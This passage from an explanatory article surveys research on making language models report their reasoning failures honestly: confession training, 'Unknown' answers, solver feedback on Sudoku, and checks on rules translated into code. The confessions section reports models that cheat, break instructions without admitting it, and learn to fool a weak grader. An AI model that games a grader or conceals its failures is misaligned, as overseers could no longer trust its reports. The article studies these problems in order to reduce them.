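A model can also learn to stop checking. In another multiplication experiment, the 4M model could choose whether to check a step, and the researchers replaced its marks with those of a checker with a fixed error rate. By the end of training, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps when the checker wrongly rejected 10% of right steps, and none when the checker wrongly rejected 40%.

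These error rates are for single steps rather than finished answers, and the models are tiny. But Lu and colleagues saw a similar shift from one kind of error to another in ordinary Qwen models. Chen and colleagues rewarded each verdict directly, which avoids giving the model an incentive to accept errors in order to save attempts.

### Training a model to report its failures

A model may detect an error and not mention it, so another approach is to train the report separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, when prompted for one in a system message. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

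During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting a failure does not lower that reward. On a puzzle, a checker could supply the true list of broken rules, but the method does not require a checker. It assumes that supporting a true account with evidence is usually easier for a model than inventing a convincing false one.

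One of the examples resembles a constraint puzzle. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first three sentences as having 12, 18 and 12 words, but they had 11, 19 and 20. Its confession reported that the letter had broken this rule.

OpenAI tested the model in settings designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating or ignoring instructions. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model did as it was told, so it is not a false claim rate. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

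It is also unclear how much the training contributed to this result. GPT-5 Thinking might have admitted most violations without it if asked for the same report. The company compared the model with a control that had no confession training, but the post gives no figures. Even a clear improvement would not necessarily mean that the model had become more honest, since a more thorough report is more likely to mention the violation being tested for.

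OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. If that was also true before training, training had little deliberate concealment to remove. A stronger test would use a setting where models without confession training hide their failures. Asking for the same report in an ordinary follow-up question would also show whether the special format matters.

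OpenAI came closer to such a test when it trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool, using the same grader for answers and confessions. The model increasingly fooled the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its violations. A run with the same grader but no confession reward would show how much of this improvement came from the reward.

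The main limitation of confessions for puzzles is that a model can only confess an error it finds. If it misses a repeated digit in a Sudoku grid in its answer and again in its confession, both outputs will be wrong. Confessions also don't remove false claims from the main answer, so they don't help a reader who sees only that answer.

### Training a model to answer "unknown"

A model can also avoid a false claim by declining to answer when the clues don't settle the question. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained models to do this on puzzles about the prices of dishes. Here is a small example of the same kind:

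```
A pie costs $8.
A soup costs $3 more than a pie.
A curry costs twice as much as a soup.
How much does a curry cost?
```

The answer is $22. Without the second clue, nothing connects the soup to the pie, so the right answer is "Unknown". The real puzzles had 15 prices and took 5 to 14 steps to solve. The researchers removed a necessary clue from exactly half of them.

Plain GRPO failed with all three models, which had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They ended up answering "Unknown" to every puzzle, which was right exactly half the time. Before training, they had solved fewer than 1% of the answerable puzzles, so GRPO rarely had a correct solution to reinforce. But it did reward an occasional "Unknown" on the unanswerable puzzles, which probably taught the models to give that answer every time.

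On the answerable half, "Unknown" is a false statement about the puzzle, much like calling a solvable Sudoku impossible.

The proposed fix, ANCHOR, adds a worked correct solution to every group of attempts, as if the model had written it. (ANCHOR is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' anchoring.) At least one attempt in each group then gets a higher reward than the failures, so the model has something to learn from. The researchers also tried training on easier puzzles first. The table shows accuracy on answerable puzzles, then on unanswerable ones.

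| Training | 0.6B | 1.7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| With worked solutions | 22.9%, 98.3% | 99.3%, 99.3% | 39.4%, 91.9% |
| Easier puzzles first | 0%, 100% | 94.9%, 99.3% | 99.0%, 89.2% |
| Both | 29.3%, 96.6% | 98.7%, 99.7% | 97.6%, 99.7% |

Worked solutions made the 1.7B model nearly perfect, but the other two models still answered "Unknown" far too often. Liu and colleagues also trained the models on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. Starting with easier puzzles gave better overall accuracy than worked solutions in four of six comparisons across both kinds of puzzle.

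After fine-tuning followed by GRPO, the 3B model collapsed in the opposite direction on the logic puzzles. It answered that every conclusion followed, including those that did not.

Both remedies need preparation. Worked solutions require a program that can solve every training puzzle, and the easier puzzles have to match the model's ability. When the "easy" price puzzles had eight prices instead of five, the 3B model failed to learn from them.

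### Letting a checker decide

A checker can also help after training, each time a model answers. It can send errors back to the model or control which answers readers see described as valid.

*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà, 2026) gave models 200 Sudokus as images and tested feedback based on a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies all the compulsory conditions and as many of the optional ones as it can. The rules of Sudoku were compulsory and the model's digits were optional. If the model put a 5 in two cells of the same row, for instance, the solver had to drop at least one of them. It reported the dropped digits as conflicts.

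The model then tried again, for up to 30 minutes per puzzle. In one version of the test, the feedback stated only that the grid contained conflicts. In the other, it also listed the conflicting digits and highlighted them in the image.

| Model | Puzzles solved with a bare verdict | Puzzles solved with conflicts listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 73 |
| Molmo2 | 17 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10 | 13 |

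Both versions included a reliable checker, so the table shows only the value of the extra detail. The earlier puzzle studies with GPT-4 had shown that a checker could help even without such detail.

The list of conflicts may also reveal which digits are wrong, in addition to which rules the grid breaks. If the solver treats the printed clues as fixed, the digits it drops are exactly the wrong ones, because an ordinary Sudoku has only one solution. A message such as "row 3 contains two 5s" reveals less and might help less.

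Feedback reduces failures, but it doesn't ensure that the model reports the remaining ones accurately. GPT-5.5 still failed on 127 of the 200 puzzles with the more detailed feedback. The prompt restricted its answers to digits, so the study could not measure false claims of validity.

The software around a model can handle the remaining failures by withholding any statement of success until the grid passes a check of the puzzle's constraints. Here it would label 73 grids valid and 127 puzzles unsolved, regardless of the model's own assessment. It would also have to remove or override any claims in the model's text. To confirm a claim that no solution exists, it would need a proof to check.

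The solver could complete each of these Sudoku puzzles in a few seconds, so someone who only wants the solution doesn't need the model to find it.

### When the rules are translated wrongly

One checker works for every ordinary Sudoku, but each work schedule has its own rules, which a model may have to turn into code. For example, a hospital might require that nobody works a day shift straight after a night shift. If the model leaves out this rule, a solver may produce a rota that breaks it, and a checker based on the same code will correctly report that the rota satisfies every rule in the code.

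Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, measured how often such translations go wrong. Three models wrote programs for 100 kinds of problem, such as scheduling and routing, and the researchers ran the programs on 4,577 cases. In one version, the model wrote the search code itself. In the other two, it only stated the rules, either in Python or in MiniZinc, a specialised language, and a standard solver did the search. The table shows the share of returned solutions that a separate reference checker rejected.

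| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the search | 39.1% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| Solver, rules in Python | 16.1% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Solver, rules in MiniZinc | 11.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |

If the software had claimed that every solution it returned was correct, these percentages would be the share of its claims that were false. On optimisation problems, a valid plan counts as correct only if it is also the best possible one. MiniZinc gave the lowest rates, but its programs also returned fewer solutions. With GPT-5.3-Codex, they returned a solution in 57% of cases, compared with 79% when the rules were in Python.

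The solver itself was reliable, so Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in the translations. They examined the twelve problems that accounted for most of the solutions that contradicted the reference rules when the model stated the rules in Python. They traced the failures to four causes:

- **Dropped rules (38%).** The model left out one or two rules, typically from a long description.
- **Mismatched output (36%).** The model and the reference checker used different conventions for writing a solution.
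- **A remembered problem (16%).** The model encoded a familiar problem instead of the one described.
- **Misread codes (10%).** In one routing problem, a fuel cost of 0 meant a free route, but GPT-5.3-Codex read it as no route.

Output in the wrong format can still contain a good solution. In a kidney-exchange problem, for example, all three models marked unmatched pairs as matched with themselves, a notation the reference checker did not accept.

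Dropped rules are more worrying because the solver reports success, so the models get no error message to respond to. The models could revise their programs up to four times, but the tests at that stage checked only whether a program ran, finished in time and gave output in the right format.

Testing the checker can expose a missing rule. For each rule, someone who knows the task can write an answer that breaks only that rule, and the checker should reject it. For the hospital, this could be a rota that is valid except that one nurse works Monday night and Tuesday morning. The tests should also include valid answers, because *VerifierBench* found that models often write checkers that are too strict.

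Having a second model write another checker from the same description is less reliable, because both models may make the same mistake. On five of the twelve problems that Wang and colleagues examined, all three models returned solutions that contradicted the reference rules.
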